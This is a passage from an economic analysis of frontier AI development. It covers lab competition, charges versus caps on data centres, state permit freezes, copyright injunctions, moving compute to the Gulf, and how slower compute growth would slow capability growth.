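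New companies that want to lead can still find investors. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion in April 2025 before it had a product. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about the same amount that July. Two billion dollars would pay for four training runs at $500 million each, but it would cover only about two months of the compute Anthropic used for research and internal work in early 2026. An entrant with that much money can test a new idea, but it needs far more to repeat everything the leaders do.

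### What fewer rivals would do to the pace

Competition can push developers to release models sooner and spend less on safety, as Vipra and Korinek note, so a smaller field might slow down. However, two leading developers that watch each other closely may feel as much pressure as six would. A smaller field would also make a deliberate slowdown easier to agree on and check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower improvement in September 2026. His company released new models on 9 November, a day before it set the price range for its shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

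*Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues, presents a theory in which more competition encourages innovation by companies that are level with their rivals but discourages it by those that lag. A company's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profits before and after an advance. Suppose two level rivals compete fiercely and earn $2 billion each, while a clear leader would earn $10 billion. Pulling ahead is worth $8 billion. If they competed gently and earned $5 billion each, it would be worth only $5 billion. But for a company that has fallen behind and earns nothing, catching up is worth $2 billion if competition is fierce and $5 billion if it is gentle.

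The researchers tested this on listed British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Aamir Hashmi later found only a mildly negative relationship between the two in American data.

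Frontier AI is hard to place on that curve, if the curve applies at all. Observer puts Anthropic's operating margin for the third quarter at minus 3 per cent, which by the study's measure would mean extreme competition, but the company's 85 per cent margin before research and overheads would suggest very little competition. Patents are also a poor measure of innovation in an industry that keeps its methods secret, and the study compares whole industries, while the pace of frontier AI depends on a handful of companies.

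The theory suggests that it matters which developer leaves or falls behind. If higher costs remove a distant follower, OpenAI and Anthropic still compete with each other and have no new reason to slow down. If a court order or an expensive loan holds back one of the two, the other gains a lead and has less need to hurry, while the one behind has less to gain from catching up.

Developers that leave the frontier also free compute for those that stay. Two labs that repeat each other's experiments waste some of their compute, and a single lab with all their chips could run larger experiments. But separate labs try different ideas. If each of two labs has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding an important method within a year, the chance that at least one finds it is 51 per cent. No one knows whether one lab with twice the compute could do better than that.

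Pooling compute moves a developer ahead by only a few months. A developer that doubled its compute by absorbing an equal rival would reach that level about five months sooner than by growing fivefold a year, and it would then need new chips to keep growing. Colossus 1 amounts to about 300,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, and Anthropic had at least a million at the end of 2025. The lease therefore gave Anthropic at most two months' worth of growth, and Anthropic said it would use the chips mainly to serve customers. Still, the lease moved partly idle chips from a lagging developer to a leading one that was short of them. On that evidence, consolidation is more likely to speed progress slightly at first than to slow it.

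## When does a rule limit quantity instead of raising cost?

A rich developer can get more chips by outbidding its rivals, but it can't buy a permit from a state that has stopped issuing them. Developers can still pay to get around many refusals by buying their own power stations, moving to a different site or settling with whoever objects.

### Charges, caps and permission

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked when a regulator should cap an activity rather than charge for it. A regulator that knew exactly what the activity was worth to companies could get the same result either way, but in practice it has to guess. If it guesses wrong under a charge, companies will do more or less of the activity than it intended, though the cost of each unit stays the same. A cap holds the quantity and lets the cost vary.

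Suppose, with invented figures, that developers would build 12 gigawatts (GW) of data centres in a state with no rule, and that every $1 billion charged per gigawatt reduces that by 1 GW. A charge of $2 billion per gigawatt then has the same effect as a cap of 10 GW. But if developers turn out to want 15 GW, the same charge leaves them building 13 GW, more than the state had expected with no rule. The cap still holds them to 10 GW, and permission to build one more gigawatt becomes worth $5 billion.

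Which of the two does better depends on the harm. For straight-line costs and benefits, Weitzman's result applied to this case is

*advantage of a charge over a cap = σ² × (C − B) ÷ 2C²*

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about what a gigawatt is worth, C is how fast that worth falls as companies build more, and B is how fast the harm from each further gigawatt rises. In the example C is $1 billion and the error is $3 billion, so σ² is 9. If each gigawatt does $0.5 billion more harm than the one before, the charge comes out $2.25 billion ahead. If each does $2 billion more harm, the cap comes out $4.5 billion ahead. Somebody who worries about household power bills therefore has reason to prefer a charge, and somebody who thinks AI becomes far more dangerous past a certain level has reason to prefer a cap.

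Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew a related legal distinction in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants a thing must buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, they can take it without the owner's consent and pay what a court thinks it was worth. Some things are inalienable, meaning the law forbids their sale even between willing parties. Calabresi and Melamed saw liability rules as useful where a buyer would need consent from many owners, since a few could hold out for an enormous sum.

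| Measure | Can a developer pay its way through? |
|---|---|
| Higher electricity tariff or grid-upgrade fee | Yes, at a set price |
| Damages for copying | Yes, at the court's price |
| Local zoning consent | Only if local officials will make a deal |
| Grid queue | Seldom directly, but it can pay for its own power |
| Permit freeze or moratorium | Not while it lasts |
| Court order to withdraw a model | Only by settling with the claimant |

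Most new American rules on data centres belong in the first row. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) reports that Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt on contracts signed from January 2027. The developer of a gigawatt site would have to put up as much as $1.5 billion, or 3 per cent of what the site might cost to build. The developer gets the collateral back if it keeps its commitments, so the real cost is tying up the money, perhaps $120 million a year at 8 per cent interest. Amazon can easily afford that, but it might put a developer that has no customer yet out of business.

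Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, sort politicians' promises in much the same way. They worry little about candidates who only want conditions, because a developer can meet them by funding a grid upgrade or changing its cooling design, but it can't build without an approval that the state no longer issues.

### What states have stopped

Maine's legislature passed a bill in April 2026 that would have limited the quantity of new data centres by stopping permits for those above 20 megawatts until November 2027. It would have been the first statewide freeze, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Mills (2026) told legislators that she would have signed it with an exemption for a project in the town of Jay, which wanted the investment. Support was well short of the two-thirds needed to override her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills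 Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026), so the veto probably killed the bill. She did sign a separate bill that raises the cost of data centres by excluding them from some business incentives.

New York went further in July, when it banned new data centres above 50 megawatts for a year.

Texas matters more, because Barkin and colleagues expect it to provide nearly 30 per cent of the capacity that the United States adds in 2028. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data-centre projects, and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, stopped reviewing new large connections. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the queue held more than 1,800 projects totalling 474 GW, over five times the grid's record demand. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) points out that the chair of the state's utility commission had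 already said in June that much of this would never be built.

A developer with its own gas plant could still have operated without a grid connection. On 21 September Abbott blocked this too, by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audit was complete. But an automated website kept approving construction for about a month, including projects for OpenAI and Amazon, until officials took it down and suspended 17 permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas has suspended 17 data center construction permits* (2026).

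Abbott lost re-election on 3 November, and the regulator resumed normal reviews two weeks later. Its first permit for a data centre seems to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. In late November, ERCOT's hold on grid connections was still in place, pending a report due on 10 December and a utility commission meeting a week later.

Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and has promised a new moratorium until the legislature protects residents. She doesn't think she can stop projects already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. A bill backed by most state senators would set rules on cooling, water, grid costs and tax breaks from September 2027, so the pause could plausibly end then.

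The broadest cap, the bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez to halt new AI data centres nationwide, remains a proposal. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump, whose administration treats data centres as a national priority, could veto the bill. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Cancelled, moved or late

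Local opposition blocked or delayed American data center projects worth at least $156 billion in 2025, according to the most quoted measure, Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*. (The same page also gives $152 billion.) Developers cancelled 31 of the 48 projects behind the figure and delayed the other 17 (Industrial Info Resources, 2026). The pace then picked up, with at least 75 projects worth over $130 billion cancelled or delayed in the first three months of 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

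These totals overstate the lost compute because they count projects that are a few months late together with cancelled ones. The published counts also don't show how many of the 31 cancelled projects were replaced by projects on other sites. Developers routinely apply in several places for one data centre, so a cancellation may mean they chose another location. The research firm Sightline Climate had only nine cancelled projects in its database when Axios reported on it in 2026.

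Delay is far more common, and much of it is not caused by opponents. In OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026), Sightline says that 26 per cent of the capacity due in 2025 was delayed, and attributes this to power and construction problems as well as permits. Rystad Energy expects slow construction to delay nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for 2027 and 2028 beyond its planned year, far more than the pauses will.

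Local bans on data centers have had a small effect. Of about 21 GW planned in areas with a moratorium, only three projects totalling 2.3 GW are likely to be late, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most of the bans don't cover the relevant site or permit, or expire before the developer needs an approval. The count leaves out the Texas permit freeze and comes from a firm that sells forecasts of the buildout, though the firm did check each project.

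Rystad Energy estimates that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW of capacity, or about 7 GW if officials then took six to eight months to issue approvals instead of two. If the pauses lasted another year, they would delay over 10 GW, and the United States would have about 170 GW installed at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. That shortfall equals roughly three months of building at the forecast rate of about 30 GW a year. Rystad expects most of the delayed capacity to be running by the end of 2030, which would make this a one-off delay.

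Others expect worse. Gordon Johnson of the investment adviser GLJ Research told CBS News that Hinojosa's win could stall 13 GW (*Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*). Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* counts 159 GW of planned capacity across nine states whose governors or governors-elect back a pause. That is the capacity the pauses could affect, and much of it would never have been built anyway.

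### What a month is worth

A developer will pay to avoid a delay if the delay would cost more than avoiding it. For example, a gigawatt site that cost $50 billion might have all its chips installed but no power. If the equipment lasts five years, an idle month wastes a sixtieth of its life, or about $830 million. Interest at 8 per cent adds $330 million, bringing the owner's cost for the month to nearly $1.2 billion.

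If the owner sees the delay coming and hasn't yet bought the chips, only the building and its power equipment stand idle. Epoch AI puts their cost at about $14 billion per gigawatt, and a month's interest on that is $93 million. The Carnegie Endowment's estimate for a delayed 100-megawatt centre, scaled up tenfold, falls in between at $420 million or more a month. These sums exclude any business a lab might lose to a rival.

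The developer can compare this with the cost of building its own gas plant. *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026), from the business school HEC Paris, describes research by Olivier Darmouni, Clemens Lehner and Yuqi Zhang. They estimate that enough new gas plants for 113 GW of data centres would cost about $300 billion, or $2.7 billion per gigawatt. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators. If it builds a third more capacity than it uses, the plant costs about $3.5 billion per gigawatt used.

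Suppose the developer runs the plant for five years while it waits for the grid and then scraps it, and that fuel and maintenance cost $40 per megawatt-hour. Its power costs about $1.06 billion a year, double the $526 million it would pay the grid at $60. Over the five years the premium comes to about $2.65 billion. (If it kept the plant for 20 years, the premium would almost vanish, leaving aside interest.)

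| Situation | Cost of a month's delay | Delay avoided that pays for the gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Finished site with its chips | $1.2 billion | About 2 months |
| Carnegie estimate, scaled up | $0.42 billion | About 6 months |
| Finished building, no chips yet | $0.09 billion | About 28 months |

The time a gas plant saves varies from place to place. According to ITIF's *Four Reasons New AI Data Centers Won't Overwhelm the Electricity Grid*, projects that the mid-Atlantic grid operator PJM approved in 2025 had waited eight years in its queue, while designing and building a data centre takes 20 to 54 months. Private power saves only the waiting time left after the data centre is built, so it would save three and a half to just over six years. That is probably an overestimate, because PJM's queue consists mainly of power stations and a developer may also have to wait for turbines. But even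 a one-year saving would pay for the plant in the first two rows of the table.

### Sites with power, and several at once

Another way to save time is to buy land beside a power station. McEntush (2026), in *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*, describes how this can turn a refusal into a bill. Amazon bought a campus next to a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the federal grid regulator rejected a request to send it more power directly. The companies then restructured the deal, and Amazon now pays for delivery like any other customer. In Texas, regulators let CyrusOne put a 760-megawatt campus beside a gas plant on condition that it can cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes. (Like Perault, McEntush writes for Andreessen Horowitz.)

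Amazon also paid $427 million for a former university campus in Ashburn, Virginia, roughly four times its assessed value, because the zoning seemed to allow data centres. The premium of about $320 million is less than the cost of a month's delay on the Carnegie estimate. But paying it did not guarantee the county's permission to build. Residents objected, the county disputed what the land could legally hold, and in October 2026 Amazon agreed never to build data centres there (Freedom Bunker, *Data Center Alley Goes Dark*, 2026).

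Developers can also spread their work across sites, even for a single training run, as Google did when it trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023. The sites then need fast links between them. Spreading the work protects a developer only if the sites don't all depend on politicians with similar views. Cleanview found that every site OpenAI has planned is in a state whose new governor backed a pause during the campaign.

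On-site gas has the same weakness, because a gas plant needs an air permit. Cleanview reports that about 56 GW of the planned capacity in states where pauses are coming includes on-site gas, and 45 GW of that is in Texas. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline to Project Jupiter, a campus for OpenAI. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Oracle responded with a force majeure notice, which limits what it owes if events beyond its control delay the project.

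### Will power be the limit?

ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes moratoriums, treats electricity as a problem that money and planning can solve. Demand on a grid peaks for only a few hours a year, so a data centre that cuts its use in those hours can draw on plants that otherwise sit idle. Developers can also build their own generation and sign contracts that protect other customers. The cost estimates support this view. Darmouni and colleagues project an electricity bill of $85 billion a year for 113 GW in 2035, or about $750 million per gigawatt, which is small compared with the cost of the chips.

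But one of ITIF's four reasons not to worry is that slow permits, construction and grid connections for data centres will keep demand well below what developers have announced. If so, those delays already limit quantity, whatever developers are willing to pay. ITIF's short-term forecasts have also been poor. In spring 2026 it suggested that the hyperscalers' capital spending could halve that year, and that OpenAI's Stargate project in Texas had stalled. Instead, spending rose to a record, and by September Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at the Texas campus.

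Those who expect power to be the limit cite shortages of workers and turbines as well as permits. The Week quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may get built in the near term, and a Bloomberg columnist's warning that AI companies could end up with chips and nowhere to plug them in. In *Datacenters 2027*, however, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count more than 24 GW in advanced construction at just 40 campuses. They expect the world to add over 50 GW in 2027 and think the shortage could move from power to chips.

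A freeze on building a data centre does not slow frontier AI if the site would have stood empty for lack of chips. In spring 2026 chips were the tighter limit. Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis said in Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* that there weren't enough of them to fill the data centres under construction. That probably holds through 2027, since builders have already started on about three quarters of the capacity due that year in the American states that Barkin and colleagues examined. For 2028 they forecast 62 GW of additions, most of it not yet begun. Sites could become the tighter limit then, if the freezes last and chip factories keep expanding.

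### What a court could order

Damages put a price on past copying, while an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can take a product off the market. American copyright law also lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, it asked for this remedy against models trained on its articles. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a copyright owner who wins such an order holds a property right, and the developer has to pay the owner's price or do without the work.

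American judges don't grant injunctions automatically. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, the Supreme Court held that the claimant must show, among other things, that money would not make up for the harm and that an order would serve the public interest. A developer would answer that money is enough because authors routinely license their books for it, and that an order would hurt the public because millions of people use the model. The books in one training set have hundreds of thousands of owners, so a judge may also prefer damages for the reason Calabresi and Melamed gave.

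Courts also disagree about whether a model is a copy. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine German songs and granted an injunction as well as damages. The order concerned those lyrics and did not take ChatGPT off the market. The same month, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model that stores no pictures is not an infringing copy. No court appears to have ordered a frontier developer to withdraw or destroy a leading model. Anthropic's settlement with authors required the company to destroy its pirated files, but it kept its models.

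Regulators have come closer to limiting quantity. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a small photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, then restored access after adding privacy notices and controls.

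An order to withdraw a leading model would cost its developer far more than the damages seen so far. If Anthropic had withdrawn its newest models for a month in the third quarter of 2026, it would have put about $4.5 billion of revenue at risk, three times the book settlement. The developer could train a replacement without the disputed works, which might take weeks or months and cost about $500 million, the price of a leading training run. It would keep its chips, its staff and most of what it had learned from its experiments. Knowing this, the claimants could ask for a share of the lost revenue in exchange for dropping the order.

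## Would the work move to the Gulf or other cheaper places?

A permit freeze in Texas wouldn't stop a developer from building in Ohio or Abu Dhabi. Developers that lose one site usually try another state first. If many states froze permits at once, or if building anywhere in the United States became much more expensive, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia would be obvious alternatives, because both have energy and money and want data centres.

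### What can move

Training can be done at a distance because a run takes in data and produces a file. If the training text takes up 60 terabytes and the finished model 2 terabytes, a link of 100 gigabits per second would carry the text to Abu Dhabi in 80 minutes and the model back in under three. The chips in a run still need very fast links to one another, so a developer would move whole clusters.

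Most customers could also use a model that runs abroad. Light in a glass fibre covers the 11,000 kilometres between New York and Abu Dhabi in about 55 milliseconds, so the round trip adds a little over a tenth of a second to an answer that may take several seconds to write.

Moving abroad helps with electricity, permits and grid connections, but does little about the larger costs. Chips cost much the same everywhere. Staff and customers mostly stay where they are, and some costs remain as a result. The EU's AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever the developer trained them. Copyright liability depends more on where the copying or training happens. Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training on its pictures, because it could not show that the training happened in Britain. But a company that copies books in California can still be sued in an American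 court.

### Chips need Washington's consent

Nearly all frontier developers outside China depend on American-designed chips, whose export the US government can block. In November 2025 it let two state-backed companies, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia, each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Humain's latest order is for about 27,000 chips, which need 84 megawatts (MW) of power, so 35,000 would need roughly 110 MW.

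In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs American export controls, gave the UAE much freer access to AI chips by moving it into a favoured group of countries. The exemption covers the Emirati government and approved companies. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, names G42, Amazon and xAI among those that no longer need licences. Licence applications used to take months and often ran late, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded with Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. G42's exemption is guaranteed for only nine months, though G42 plans to become an American company. The rule doesn't cover Saudi Arabia.

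The newspaper's title suggests that the UAE owes this access partly to its help in the war, and a later administration could withdraw it. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* reports that Washington has already refused ByteDance and Alibaba more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. A developer can escape a state's rules by moving abroad, but escaping a federal rule that way requires Washington to allow the chip exports. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would ban those exports.

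### What the Gulf has built

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt (GW) of a planned 5 GW campus near Abu Dhabi. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed no running capacity on 23 November 2026, but its latest satellite image was a year old. It projected that the first two buildings, totaling 200 MW, would open in December and the full gigawatt in January 2028. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May that the first advanced chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

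Humain has larger targets but smaller orders. It aims for 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Its Nvidia order begins with 14 MW in late 2026 and adds 70 MW from mid-2027, including 50 MW for an unnamed American client. AMD chips are already serving its customers, and Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports plans for up to 250 MW more from 2027. Nebius has a preliminary agreement for half of the first 100 MW at Oxagon, on the Red Sea. EnterpriseAM expects capacity there from late 2027, while CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center* gives 2028.

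| Project | Announced capacity | Running in late November 2026 | Chip access | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW, within a 5 GW campus | None confirmed | No licence needed by approved companies | OpenAI; Emirati government and businesses also expected |
| Humain | More than 6 GW by 2034 | Some Nvidia and AMD systems; total not published | Up to 35,000 Nvidia chips approved in 2025 | Saudi government and businesses, Adobe |

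Humain's current customers don't appear to be using it to train frontier models. Adobe, for example, uses it to write captions for regional data, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*.

### What the war changed

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. In April, Iran's armed forces issued a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of the site.

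Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Most of it would probably become a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, with air defences and more backup power. The first phase would go ahead with some changes. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. An executive at Khazna, which is building the campus, says in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that the war caused no delivery delays because the equipment was already on site. Khazna sells this capacity and so has a commercial reason to sound confident, but its target of 200 MW in 2026 matches Epoch AI's figure.

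The later phases will probably be worse affected. Each extra site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup generators, and splitting a cluster between sites can slow a training run, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out.

Insurance could be a larger cost. Ordinary property policies exclude war damage, so an owner has to buy separate cover, carry the risk itself or persuade a government to carry it. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to cost $37.9 billion. Insurers negotiate war premiums privately, but at an assumed rate of 1 per cent of value a year, covering the site would cost about $380 million annually.

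The war's effect on energy prices matters less, because electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost. About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas used to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, so fighting there threatens importing countries in Asia and Europe most.

### Cheap power is a weak reason to move

Electricity makes up only about 7 per cent of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt American data centre, so cheaper power in the Gulf would save little. The UAE is building a $6.1 billion solar and battery project to supply 1 GW around the clock. Spread over 25 years at 7 per cent interest, that investment comes to about $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh) before maintenance. Epoch AI puts the American average at $83, so a data centre would save about $165 million a year, or 2 per cent of its total yearly cost. The assumed war insurance would cost more than twice that saving.

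Opening a year sooner could be worth far more than the saving on power. Scaling the Carnegie Endowment's estimate up to a gigawatt puts the value at about $5 billion, or roughly 30 years of that saving. The National attributes the UAE's speed to state-backed bodies that plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together.

But building in the UAE is faster only than building at American sites that are stuck. Builders began clearing land for Stargate UAE in June 2025, so on Epoch AI's dates it will take 18 months to reach 200 MW and 31 months to reach 1 GW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest data centres it tracks, most of them American, go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives build times from just over one year to 3.6 years. A similar data centre in Ajman,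 another emirate, is more than a year late. A developer stuck in an American grid queue can often build its own gas plant, if the state grants the permit.

State capital is another attraction. If a Gulf fund lent the $37.9 billion over five years at 4 per cent instead of 6, the borrower would save nearly $500 million a year, three times what it would save on power. But Gulf investors can also fund data centres elsewhere. The UAE promised to invest in Stargate's American sites in return for chips, and Gulf funds have reportedly discussed joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). State money has limits too. Humain wants to rely less on its owner, the Saudi wealth fund, and is seeking $2.5 billion from a new data-centre fund.

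Norway has cheaper power and no war. Wholesale electricity on the Nordic exchange averaged about €36 ($39) per MWh in 2024, before grid fees and taxes. In July 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate Norway near Narvik, with 230 MW and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. But that is less than a quarter of Stargate UAE's capacity, and a small country's grid can't quickly take many projects of that size.

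| | United States | UAE | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per MWh | $83, average industrial price | About $60, estimated from new plant | About $39 wholesale in 2024 |
| Time to power | Just over 1 to 3.6 years at large sites, longer in a crowded queue | 18 months to the first 200 MW | About 17 months, as planned near Narvik |
| Financing | Private lenders and investors | State-backed companies and funds | Mostly private |
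| Main political risk | State freezes, perhaps a national one | War, loss of chip access | Competition for grid capacity |

Malaysia has attracted data centres without especially cheap power. Its average electricity tariff was around $105 per MWh in 2025, above the American figure. Developers built there after neighbouring Singapore stopped approving new sites.

### What happened when factories faced stricter rules

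Economists have long studied whether industry leaves places that tighten environmental rules. The American Clean Air Act offers a good test because it puts stricter limits on polluting plants in counties whose air fails federal standards. Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and compared changes at companies with plants under the stricter limits with changes at other companies, allowing for industry trends. It found that the rules led the regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. The companies did not favour developing countries in particular.

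Activity also shifted within the United States. Michael Greenstone found in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002) that between 1972 and 1987, strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to other counties. He could not tell how many of those jobs moved elsewhere in the country and how many disappeared.

Data centres may be more mobile than those factories. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), by Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier, found that the industries with the highest pollution costs were also the hardest to move, which helps explain why so many studies found little effect on trade. A cement works has to be near its customers, whereas a data centre can serve distant ones by cable. The factories could also stay and pay their higher costs, so a building ban would give developers a stronger reason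 to leave. But the factories didn't need Washington's permission to equip a plant abroad.

### How much relocation could offset

Suppose American electricity doubled in price, adding $590 million a year to the cost of a one-gigawatt centre. A new centre in the UAE would avoid that increase and save another $165 million, but war insurance might cost $380 million. It would then cost about $215 million more than an American centre did before the price rise, so moving would offset a little over 60 per cent of the increase. Only new sites would offer this saving, and they take 18 months or more to build. If chips became more expensive everywhere, moving would not offset any of that increase.

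Building abroad is a slow way to respond to a delay. If a developer started a copy of Stargate UAE in January 2027 and matched its projected pace, it would have 200 MW in July 2028 and 1 GW in August 2029. A Texas pause that ended in September 2027 would be over ten months before even the 200 MW was ready. Projects already under way could help sooner, but Stargate UAE and Humain's firmest plans come to about 1.4 GW by the end of 2028. The United States would build that much in two and a half weeks at the 30 GW a year that Rystad Energy forecasts. Developers had already planned this capacity too, so it would replace lost American compute only if they took it from other users.

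A national freeze on all construction from January 2027 to August 2029 would leave a far larger gap, because the United States would lose almost 80 GW at the forecast rate. Three new projects the size of Stargate UAE, all started at once, would replace about 4 per cent of that. The UAE's full campus and Humain's 2034 target together come to only 11 GW. Replacing most of the loss would take many countries and probably most of a decade, and the US government would have to keep allowing chip exports.

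A leading lab could protect itself better than these totals suggest, because it would have first claim on whatever capacity was built. At full size, Stargate UAE should hold about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. The site could repeat Grok 4's training run in about five days. But if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a leading run in January 2028 would occupy the whole site for about nine months. OpenAI could instead serve customers from Abu Dhabi, which would free up chips in the US for research.

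## How much does capability growth slow when compute growth slows?

A developer whose sites open late or whose chips cost more ends up with less compute than it planned. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) conclude that the growth of AI models' time horizon, a measure of their capability, is proportional to the growth of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

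### From compute to time horizon

A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute. If the time horizon rises by *s* per cent when effective compute rises by 1 per cent, then

*growth of time horizon = s × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)*

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so fourfold growth counts as exactly twice as fast as twofold growth.

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation that economists use for research in general:

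*yearly gain in A = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ*

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. λ measures how much research speeds up as E increases, and β measures how much harder each percentage gain in A becomes as the easy ideas run out. If E stays fixed, A's percentage growth rate keeps falling. A can grow at a steady rate only if E grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, and that rate is λ/β times the growth rate of E.

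If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, the two equations combine into

*growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute*

Whitfill and colleagues estimate *s* at about 0.45 and cite a value of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Doubling compute would then lengthen the time horizon by 37 per cent directly, and by about 85 per cent in total once the extra experiments had improved the algorithms. If compute grew fourfold a year, the time horizon would double every 6.8 months, close to the seven months that METR, the research group that devised the measure, found for 2019 to 2025.

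The researchers justify a constant *s* with OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025. They estimated the company's research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's figures, with some guesswork about which chips it used. Both compute and time horizon grew at a roughly constant rate, which the formula allows only if *s* stayed the same. But the number of researchers also grew quickly in those years, so these trends can't show that compute caused the growth in time horizon.

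### The test on Llama and Qwen

If *s* is constant, models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. This prediction is easier to check, and Whitfill and colleagues tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes, trained in much the same way. They inferred most time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, but they also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, less carefully than METR usually does.

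This gave 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers let each combination of family and benchmark have its own starting level but gave them all the same slope. That slope explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of text to model size varied. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training error at the best ratio, which improved the fit to an R² of 0.949.

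This is reasonable evidence that more training compute lengthens the time horizon in a regular way, though it comes from only two families. It doesn't test the link from experiments to better algorithms, because the algorithms within each family were the same. That link accounts for nearly half of compute's effect in the model.

### A one-off price rise and slower growth

Suppose a developer's compute normally grows fourfold a year. That is between the fivefold growth in training compute that Bengio and colleagues report and the 3.3-fold growth in the number of AI chips cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

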